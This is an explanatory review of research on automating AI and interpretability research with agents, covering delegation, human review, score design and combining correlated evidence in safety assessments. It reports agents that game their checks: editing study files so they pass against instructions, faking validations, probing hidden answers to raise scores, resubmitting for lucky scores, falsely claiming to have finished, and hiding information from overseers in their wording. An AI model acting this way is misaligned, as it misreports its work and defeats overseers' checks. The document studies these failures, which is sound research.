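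Much of what a researcher knows about a project is never written down. A programmer adding a feature often needs only the current code, but a researcher also draws on old Slack discussions, ideas that failed months ago, and intuitions picked up from colleagues. Goodfire calls the lack of long-term memory a crucial limitation of current agents.

Goodfire also objects directly to dividing the work. It argues that the most ambitious research questions "cannot be reduced to a checklist of steps" and have no stopping point that anyone could set in advance, though a bounded task needs one. This is a judgement from experience, and Goodfire did not test it experimentally. It thinks agents leave many promising leads unexplored because they lack guidance or intuition, even when they have the ability.

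The time people have to check results is the main limit on how many experiments Goodfire's agents can usefully run. The company finds the backlog tolerable because an unread result doesn't stop anyone from working on a related question, whereas unread code can make a whole program impossible to maintain. This reasoning holds as long as the experiments are separate. If agents traced circuits using labels that nobody had checked, the backlog would become much more like unread code.

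### Checking agents' work

In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk at an AI safety event, Chenhao Tan (2025) called the field a "dream problem" for research agents because the experiments need only a model and some computing power, and researchers can test most claims by intervening on the model. He said the difficulty had moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting them. One agent "validated" a circuit by checking whether each component appeared in its own list. Others claimed to have tested the importance of components by removing them, but their code contained no such test.

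Tan believes that automation will not advance interpretability unless evaluation is partly automated too. *The Story is Not the Science*, a paper from his group, describes agents that check a study's code and results and test its findings on new cases. The researchers gave these agents 30 interpretability studies, 20 written by agents and 10 by people. Three of the researchers also checked the studies using the same checklists, with one person per study.

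The people found 87 problems. The agents found 67 of those and another 51 that the people had missed. If all 138 problems are real, the agents found 86% of them and the people 63%. The true gap is probably smaller, because some disagreements came from different readings of the checklist. People took an average of 2.2 hours per study. The agents usually took less than 30 minutes on studies done by agents and about an hour on those done by people.

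Agents were better than human reviewers at finding problems that only appear when somebody runs the code. For example, they found that one study had calculated its main score on the first 20 examples without mentioning it, which the human reviewer missed. But only a person noticed that a neuron's reported effect came from a single task instead of the average over all of them. When the evaluating agents could not run code, their agreement with the human reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45%.

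The evaluating agents also need supervision. In early runs, some edited a study's files so that it would pass, although their instructions forbade this. Stricter instructions nearly ended this behavior. In his talk, Tan conceded that researchers do not yet know how to evaluate such agents. The paper leaves questions of novelty and importance to people, citing earlier research in which AI reviewers were ten times less likely than human reviewers to comment on these questions.

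### Open questions, graded by experts

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when people supply a question and leave the rest to an agent. They used two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answers. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it has seen before, and the agent looked for signs of this in the model's internals.

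For each question, Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and a separate budget for experiments. People intervened to fix a software bug, extend the original deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

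The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, though most of the coauthors Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also good, and both reviewers said these resembled their own early ideas. But the agents rejected them after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. One planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the rest of its time arguing that no such detector could exist. Its reviewer called the step from a few failures to that conclusion "a huge leap".

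The agents could ask other AIs to review their drafts, and their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. They added caveats and made smaller claims in response, but neither started over with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They seem to have lacked the judgement to see that a project had failed while there was still time to do something else, even though they had the evidence.

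Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The researchers repeated one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures, though it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days.

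Newer models may do better. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that almost all the tests that agents have failed were run on older models. On the leaderboards for one test of scientific work, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 10% and GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, compared with 53% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 65% for GPT-6 Astra. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with stronger models and more papers.

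### Questions with a score

Agents do much better when people give them a number to improve. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety, which is how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The score is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{method}-\text{weak}}{\text{strong}-\text{weak}}$$

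Here "weak" is the weak model's accuracy and "strong" is the accuracy of the strong model after training on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 70% would score 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. A remote program scored every attempt against answers that the agents could not see, but the agents could submit as often as they liked, so they could keep methods that scored well by chance. The agents' best method worked on new mathematics and coding data, but the second method the researchers tried worked only on mathematics. In Anthropic's production system, one of the top methods gave an improvement too small to distinguish from noise.

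Wen and colleagues varied how much direction the agents got. Agents that each started with a different, loosely worded research direction improved faster and ended with a higher score than agents without one, which soon converged on a few similar approaches. Giving agents a long list of specific ideas, which Claude had written in advance, led to much worse results. Agents given a fixed sequence of steps (propose an idea, plan, write code, test, train, analyse) also did worse than agents given no sequence, because it pushed them into full training before they had run small tests of whether an idea could work. These last two findings come from development runs that the researchers did not repeat at full scale.

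The finding about fixed steps is evidence against pipelines that divide research in advance. But prescribed steps did better when Khan and colleagues' agents explained small circuits, perhaps because every component needed the same kind of analysis. The agents working on weak supervision had to find a method, and the right next step depended on what they had just learned.

A later Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), found no benefit from human direction. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 retrained small models to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. For each kind, people chose three to five benchmarks to improve and one hidden benchmark to test the result. Each benchmark's score is again the share of a gap that a method closes, here the gap between the untrained model's score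 and a perfect one.

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method achieved 60% on two benchmarks and 0% on a third, the ordinary average would be 40%, but the geometric mean would be zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving only the easy benchmarks. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

Twenty-eight safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison isn't fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people could not revise their ideas and the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts.

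In the more relevant comparison, 30 runs in which an agent started from one of the human ideas did about as well as 30 in which it chose its own. Giving five agents different human ideas did not help either, which seems to conflict with the earlier study. This might be because the ideas were specific rather than loose directions, the agents were newer, or all of them had first read the same survey of published methods.

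| | What people supplied | Who scored the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | A research question and a budget | Authors of the original papers | 2 and 1 out of 6 |
| Wen and colleagues | A problem, a score and loose directions | A program with hidden answers | 0.97, against 0.23 for people |
| Chen and colleagues | Benchmarks and, in half of the comparison runs, an idea | Programs and AI judges | Same results with and without the human idea |

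In both of the Anthropic studies, people's most important contribution was designing the score. Chen and colleagues found that when agents improved a single benchmark, their methods did not work elsewhere, so the agents needed several well-chosen benchmarks. Wen and colleagues think the main difficulty in alignment research is shifting from having ideas to designing such measures.

Neither Anthropic study divided research completely, since the agents chose their own experiments for days at a time. Chen and colleagues came closer, since each attempt started a fresh session, trained for about 30 minutes and got its own score. A file of notes carried what the agent had learned from one attempt to the next.

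### How much of its own research Anthropic delegates

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. On Anthropic's scale, "leads" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. At the level below, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at one of these two levels. None of it had reached the top level, where an AI would find the problem, solve it and put the solution to use without people.

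A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how the company carries out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. The ratings therefore came from the same model whose role was being measured, and outsiders can't check the records. The index also covers all of Anthropic's AI research, so it gives no separate figure for interpretability. People can still choose all the questions while an AI "leads" the tasks that follow, so the rise to 26% is not evidence that people are giving up direction.

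Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, tests judgement more directly. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken an unproductive detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 gave the better answer 51% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

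In those cases, the researcher was known to have chosen badly. In 127 others where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. At these rates, the model would make the better suggestion more than half the time only if over two-thirds of a researcher's choices were bad. So models are already useful as a second opinion, particularly when a project is going badly, but the test does not show that they would choose better overall.

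### The price of human direction

Suppose people do a share $h$ of the work at their usual speed, and AI does the rest $s$ times faster. If the two parts do not overlap, the whole project runs

$$\frac{1}{h+\frac{1-h}{s}}$$

times faster than before. This is known as Amdahl's law. With $h=0.2$ and $s=50$, the project runs about 4.6 times faster, and the human part takes up 93% of the time. Doubling the AI's speed to 100 would raise the figure only to 4.8.

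| Share of the work that people keep | Rest runs 10 times faster | Rest runs 50 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 34 | 100 |

Anthropic describes direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work, which would put it in the lower half of the table. Its staff reported a smaller gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as without AI, and Anthropic suspects this was too high.

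The formula assumes that people's share of the work stays fixed, but checking grows with the number of results. If agents finished 100 interpretability studies a day and each took a person 2.2 hours to review, as in *The Story is Not the Science*, the laboratory would need about 28 full-time reviewers. Human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code.

Feature labels are the extreme case. Reading 10 million of them at 30 seconds each would take about 83,000 hours, or 42 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. This would cost about $12.5 million at the $150 an hour Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, compared with about $2,000 to generate the labels at the price Paulo and colleagues reported.

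People can instead check a random sample of 1,000 labels, which takes a little over eight hours. If 10% of all the labels are wrong, the sample would usually give an estimate between 8% and 12%. That may be enough to decide whether the labelling method works, but it would leave about a million wrong labels unidentified. Anyone relying on a particular label would still have to check it.

Another option is for AI to decide what people look at. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agent activity each week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most urgent reach a person. This keeps the human workload small, but people see only what the monitors pick out.

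### Surprising leads and unfamiliar concepts

A laboratory that assigns every task also loses some discoveries. An agent with a fixed output has no reason to follow up on something odd it notices. Wen and colleagues report that their agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. If the researchers had allowed only the directions they expected to succeed, they would have missed those results.

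Agents can make up for some of this by suggesting what to do next. Goodfire found that models propose surprisingly good follow-up experiments when they reflect on a first result, and that agents can usually run these in parallel. Reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study liked the agents' first hypotheses, and Chen and colleagues' agents did no better when given human ideas. Each task could therefore end with a short list of suggestions for a person to choose from. This would take little extra work, though it would give the person more to read. Anthropic says that its employees, working with its strongest models, already have far more ideas than they can pursue.

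People may miss concepts that no human would propose, but this is harder to judge. Wen and colleagues call a few of their agents' ideas "alien". One of these was a method that scored each training example by how well its label fitted the strong model's internal representations, then trained on the best half. The researchers could still understand all the ideas, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to change if agents are rewarded only for results.

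Chen and colleagues deliberately raised novelty by accepting only methods that an AI judge rated as new enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for flattery (human ideas scored 36) and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking (human ideas scored 41). In an independent audit of behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on flattery. These were all training methods, and neither study asked agents for new concepts to describe what happens inside a network, where human vocabulary might limit interpretability the most.

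### Judgement of importance and of results

The best evidence that people should keep choosing the questions comes from Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents had good ideas but did not know when to start again. People's ability to resist attractive wrong results is less certain. Goodfire's researchers recognised "miraculous" results that their agents had accepted, but human reviewers missed 51 of the problems that the evaluating agents reported, and human-written studies had many of the same faults as the agents'. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were more sceptical than expected. They dropped their most marketable claims when the evidence contradicted those claims, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had misrepresented results in their papers.

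Agents that pursue a score have more incentive to game it. Some of Wen and colleagues' agents worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Others noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so they could score well without using the weak model. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones.

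Chen and colleagues designed their later study with this in mind. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results, and a monitoring agent read the code before it ran. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score. They reported none of the 39 as a success. They note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

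These safeguards worked because people had set aside a test that the agents could not see. People can do the same for labels and circuits, but not yet for a complete explanation of a large model.

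## Whether many small results add up to understanding

A laboratory has to combine thousands of smaller results before it can conclude that a model is not scheming. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this combining step can go badly wrong even if every result is correct.

They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and write about alignment research as a whole. They imagine a laboratory that uses AI agents to study whether the next generation of agents is safe. The end product is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agents are not scheming. Interpretability supplies some of the evidence. To isolate the problem, they assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming.

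### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a range from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as writing code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether they are met. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, but it may still be easy to judge. For example, nobody can define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, yet people rarely get it wrong. The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies. For example, most nineteenth-century physicists believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through an invisible ether. They gave up this belief only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905.

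Physicists recover from such errors because they keep testing each other's ideas, but a laboratory that wrongly concludes an AI is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

Crisp tasks also contain fuzzy decisions. An agent that searches another model for bad behaviour decides which behaviours to look for, what situations to set up and how to read the results. An agent that locates a circuit decides which altered prompt to use.

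Training can make the remaining mistakes harder to find. If developers reward research for convincing people, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice and keep making the ones that reviewers miss. MONA also has this weakness, because its agents still have an incentive to impress their overseer. Agents also make mistakes that people don't expect. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested.

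Reviewers can catch many of today's errors fairly easily. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished 29% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to become harder to spot as agents take on work that is harder to check.

### Correlated evidence

Bowkis and colleagues also imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new AI is not scheming, that all assume the same theory of how such models behave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scheming seemed 50% likely beforehand and that the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the theory is right, the papers would have detected any scheming. If it is wrong, they would look reassuring whether or not the AI was scheming. The probability of scheming after ten reassuring papers is then about 9%. If each paper relied on a different theory,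 each with its own 10% chance of being wrong, the probability would be about one in ten billion. A reviewer who read every paper and found no mistakes could still estimate one in ten billion when the correct figure was 9%.

There is a general formula for a simpler case. Suppose $n$ findings estimate the same quantity with equally large errors, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of $\rho$. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

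$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent findings. With 100 findings and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100 divided by 30.7, or about 3.3. Adding more findings barely helps, because the result can never exceed $1/\rho$.

| Correlation between errors | 10 findings are worth | 100 findings are worth | 10,000 findings are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
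| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

A pipeline's main advantage is the number of results it can produce, but at 10,000 results, even a correlation of 0.01 between them removes almost all of that advantage.

Some of the correlation between errors comes from the agents. Copies of one model share weights and training data, and agents trained against the same reward model pick up the same biases. Human reviewers also share blind spots, and a whole field may share methods and concepts. Human research already has these last two problems, but its researchers are different people rather than copies of one model.

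In practice nobody knows $\rho$. Papers that use the same interpretability technique are obviously related, but other links are hidden. Groups of results can depend on each other even when no two of them do. For example, if someone tosses two coins and records whether they match, any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't would fail at once. One reader of the paper compared this to the pricing of mortgage securities before 2008, when analysts estimated correlations from years in which house prices only rose.

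### Labels written by one model

The formula doesn't apply directly to labels for a million different features, because those labels estimate different quantities. It applies roughly when copies of a model vote on the label for one feature. If 100 copies vote and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the vote is worth only about three independent opinions.

Correlation between errors also makes the number of wrong labels vary more from one network to the next. Suppose each of 100 labels has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the number of wrong labels has a standard deviation of 3, so it will usually be between 4 and 16. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is about 17, so one network might have almost no wrong labels while another has a third or more wrong.

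The wrong labels would probably also be related. If the labelling model tends to describe a text's topic rather than its tone, it will mislabel the features for flattery, sarcasm and insincerity. Someone looking for signs of deception would need those labels to be correct.

People can still estimate the error rate by checking a random sample. If a copy of the labelling model does the checking, it might accept mistakes it would have made itself. Another developer's model is a better checker, but it was probably trained on much of the same text.

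### Dividing up the judgement

An obvious response is to divide the final judgement in the same way as the research. People would answer smaller questions, and their answers would feed into the larger one. This is one form of scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people supervise work they can't judge directly.

Bowkis and colleagues see two problems with dividing a large question into smaller ones. The first is that some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how far results from a small, deliberately misaligned model apply to a large one. Division helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they call it an open question how often that is true of alignment research. The second problem is combining the answers. In a debate between two AIs, a claim can break down into a chain of deductions, and if every step holds, so does the claim. In a safety assessment,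 the pieces are probabilities with unknown correlations, and no existing method combines those well.

They also count steering a body of research among the tasks that are hard to supervise. Steering includes judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the work is broad enough. People still do this job in the divided pipeline, so their errors of judgement remain too. In the table, using more varied methods, so that the correlation falls from 0.3 to 0.1, would raise the value of 100 findings from 3.3 to 9.2. Producing a hundred times as many findings with the old methods would add almost nothing.

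Bowkis and colleagues suggest several lines of research:

- An agent could regularly condense a large body of work into a few new papers, and the laboratory could score these by how well another agent predicts the original conclusions from them alone. People would then have less to read and fewer correlated results to combine.
- Researchers could test agents on forecasting related events whose outcomes are known, to see whether they combine correlated evidence correctly.
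- One team could have an agent hide errors in a set of papers while another tries to find them, which would show what each kind of review misses.
- Agents could take over the records of finished research projects, whose results came out after the agents' training, and researchers could compare their progress with people's.

Safety engineers already use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how claims depend on each other, and Bowkis and colleagues think these could help. Condensing research would not remove an error shared by all the original work. Letting an agent pick the most important papers would be worse, because the result would depend entirely on that agent's judgement.

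Another reader expected people to give AI-written research less weight because they will know it contains hidden mistakes. Millions of AI papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of human ones. This reader thought the main problem would be lost productivity, with overconfidence less of a danger. Someone else in the discussion had built prototypes of a system that shows reviewers which studies share data or assumptions, but had not yet made a version they found useful.

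### What explanations leave out

Interpretability researchers can at least measure how much of a model their explanation covers, by replacing the model with the explanation and measuring how much performance drops. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire did this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method splits the model's weights into simple pieces, and a second network predicts which pieces matter at each position in a text. The model uses about 10,000 pieces in all, and an average of 205 matter at each position.

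The pieces make sense individually. In one test, researchers gave a language model several texts on which a piece mattered and one on which it did not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. When they ignored very small importance values, the model did about as well as it did with features from transcoders, which replace blocks of neurons in Anthropic's attribution graphs.

The result for the whole model is much weaker. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the average loss on new text, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. They then worked out how much of the original model's training it would take to reach the same loss.

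| Pieces left switched on | Loss | Share of training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the rest partly on at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A loss of 3.02 means that the probability of the correct token is typically about 27% lower than in the original model. This drop is modest, but models learn fastest at the start of training, so the original model had already reached this loss after 8% of its training. The "all pieces" row comes close to the original but explains little, because nobody has yet said which pieces a given text needs. The paper cites earlier work that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features and recovered 10% by the same measure. Bushnaq and colleagues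 note that such comparisons are fair only if the models were trained about equally efficiently.

The figures also depend on what researchers measure and how. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes a test on Google's Gemma 3 4B that replaced its neuron blocks either with transcoders or with a small share of the original neurons plus a simple trained correction. The second replacement preserved the model's predictions better, although its outputs were much further from the original activations. Some of what transcoders reproduce therefore doesn't affect the model's behaviour, but a laboratory that scored them on reproducing activations would still reward it.

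What replaces the missing parts can change the result even more. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a method that finds the components behind a prediction. Replacing those components quickly broke the prediction, so they were necessary. When the researchers kept only those components, the prediction survived in 33% of cases if they set everything else to zero, and in 3% if they used values from other inputs. Setting the rest to zero gives the higher rate partly because it also removes components that make the right answer less likely.

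### When explanations of single texts combine

Bushnaq and colleagues give an example of explanations that are perfect individually but worthless together. Without looking inside the network, someone could invent one piece for each training text, designed to reproduce the model's output on that text. Every text would then have a short explanation with a perfect score, but the whole set would be a lookup table that doesn't explain how the network works and fails on new text.

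To rule this out, they require that the pieces marked unimportant for a text can be removed, fully or partly, in any combination. The lookup table fails this test, because leaving on a few pieces meant for other texts ruins the output. If a set of pieces passes, the explanations can combine. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the pieces that explain the model's output on texts $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let $f(x\,|\,S)$ be the output on $x$ with only the pieces in $S$ switched on. Then

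$$f(x_1\,|\,S_1)\approx f(x_1\,|\,S_1\cup S_2)\quad\text{and}\quad f(x_2\,|\,S_2)\approx f(x_2\,|\,S_1\cup S_2)$$

People could merge the explanations of many texts into an account of one behaviour, then merge the accounts of different behaviours, and in principle continue until they had explained the whole model.

The researchers' own pieces don't yet pass a test in which a program searches for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces. After 20 search steps, the predictions differed from the original model's by 0.83, on a scale where 0 means identical. The difference was 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. In one case, 14 pieces were enough for the model to predict the closing bracket after "<u, v" with all the others off, but the prediction failed completely when the search could partly restore other pieces. The researchers don't know how much robustness is necessary.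 Requiring complete robustness might rule out good explanations, because the search can exploit faint noise in pieces that hardly matter.

A pipeline could use this idea to score combinations of explanations. Whenever an AI explained a new behaviour, a program could check that the earlier explanations still worked with the new pieces switched on. With 1,000 explanations, it could test every pair in about 500,000 checks, but it could test only a sample of the larger groups.

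### Rewarding help on unseen tasks

Other proposals score the whole directly. The forecaster who expects open-ended interpretability to need horizons of 40 to 1,000 hours also described a way to reward it:

1. An AI develops an interpretability method, using some practice tasks, and applies it to a model.
2. A second AI does new tasks about that model, once with the method's results and once without.
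3. The first AI earns a reward for how much the method helped.

In its simplest form, the reward is the average over the new tasks of

$$(q_1-q_0)+\lambda\,(c_0-c_1)$$

where $q_1$ and $c_1$ are the second AI's accuracy and computing cost with the method, $q_0$ and $c_0$ are the same without it, and $\lambda$ sets how much savings count. The tasks might include predicting which training examples would improve the model most, or finding the point in an answer at which the model becomes confident. Each is expensive to solve by running the model, but a brute-force search can find the true answer once, and then anyone can check a prediction cheaply. The forecaster thinks about 25 tasks might be enough.

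Labels that sound right but don't help would earn nothing under this scheme. Shared mistakes would also matter less, because the correct answers come from running the model instead of from another AI's opinion. But the forecaster doesn't expect the scheme to produce full understanding. Assuming it led to methods far better than human ones, the forecaster gave a 5% chance that they would completely explain the network and a 35% chance that they would explain a large part of it. The forecaster also gave a 25% chance that they would be a collection of tools for particular tasks that gives people no systematic insight, and a 15% chance that they would find the answers without interpretability.

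The scheme also brings back end-to-end scoring. The first AI gets its reward only after another AI has used its work, so it gains by planning over the whole project, which could take weeks. It also has no reason to make the method readable to humans. In the MONA loan experiment, an AI writing for a second model learned to hide information in its wording, and an interpretability method written for a second AI could become unreadable in a similar way.

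The scheme leaves a gap in the work that matters most for safety. The forecaster rules out tasks that need an AI judge, because heavy optimisation would teach the AI being optimised to exploit the judge. That excludes a direct search for situations in which a model behaves badly. The forecaster also doubts that a method developed on short texts would reveal goals that extend over a much longer time.

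### Turning a question into one number

Another writer on AI safety suggests rewriting research questions so that an agent can work on raising a single number. For example, an agent studying how to filter training data could try to reduce misbehaviour as much as possible per example removed. The writer thinks people underestimate how many questions they could convert this way, and notes that using a billion tokens on a problem costs about as much as a few hours of a person's time. The suggestion follows the example of Wen and colleagues' agents, which recovered nearly all of a measured gap in five days.

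In ambitious interpretability, the natural target would be the share of training compute that an explanation recovers with a limited number of pieces. An agent could cheat, as the lookup table shows, so scoring would have to use new texts and random or adversarial combinations of the unused pieces. Even then, an agent could score well with pieces that no person can describe.

This approach brings back long-horizon agency. An agent that spends days trying to raise a score chooses its own experiments and drops what doesn't work, so it makes most of the decisions that the divided pipeline reserves for people. If the laboratory also trains the model on that score, it brings back end-to-end scoring. The writer accepts that a carelessly designed target encourages reward hacking, and recommends keeping the final test data out of the agent's reach and setting traps that expose cheating.

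### Where separate scores run out

Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" research, a clear quantity measures success. In empirical science, people also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and how to interpret it, but they can make predictions and run more tests. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, people have no clear measure and can't test predictions, so they can only think and argue, and they often go on disagreeing.

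The results of labelling features and locating circuits can mostly be measured. Explaining what components do is empirical, so its scores are less reliable. Deciding what kind of pieces a network has, or what would count as explaining it, is conceptual. A safety case, the argument that an AI is safe enough to use, is also partly conceptual because it has to combine different kinds of evidence into one assessment of risk. A laboratory could give these conceptual tasks to an AI in short pieces, but it would have no reliable way to score them.

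Carlsmith doubts that dividing the evaluation would always help. He points out that a huge team of ordinary online workers probably could not judge new work in string theory, even if the job were split into small parts and AIs debated the issues for them. He thinks evaluation is easier for research at the level of the best human experts than for research far beyond it.

He is still fairly optimistic, because other sciences also need good ways to evaluate AI work, which gives companies strong reasons to develop them. He also thinks that building AIs as good as the best human alignment researchers may take a great deal of empirical work but no major conceptual advances. Those AIs could then run many experiments on oversight to find out which methods work before people rely on those methods for conceptual questions.

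Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is optimistic for a different reason. In *Alignment is not solved*, he describes how Claude increasingly took over his team's research during 2025, including writing almost all the code and doing most of the transcript reading. He expects an automated researcher to arrive through many small improvements, which would let people adjust their safeguards along the way. He grants that fuzzy tasks such as research taste might become the bottleneck.

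One reader objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would make the same ones. Leike replied that most of the small judgement calls in research don't matter much, and that people will keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they can notice shared errors and change the agents' instructions. This oversight depends on people recognising shared errors, which Bowkis and colleagues doubt they can do for the hardest judgements.
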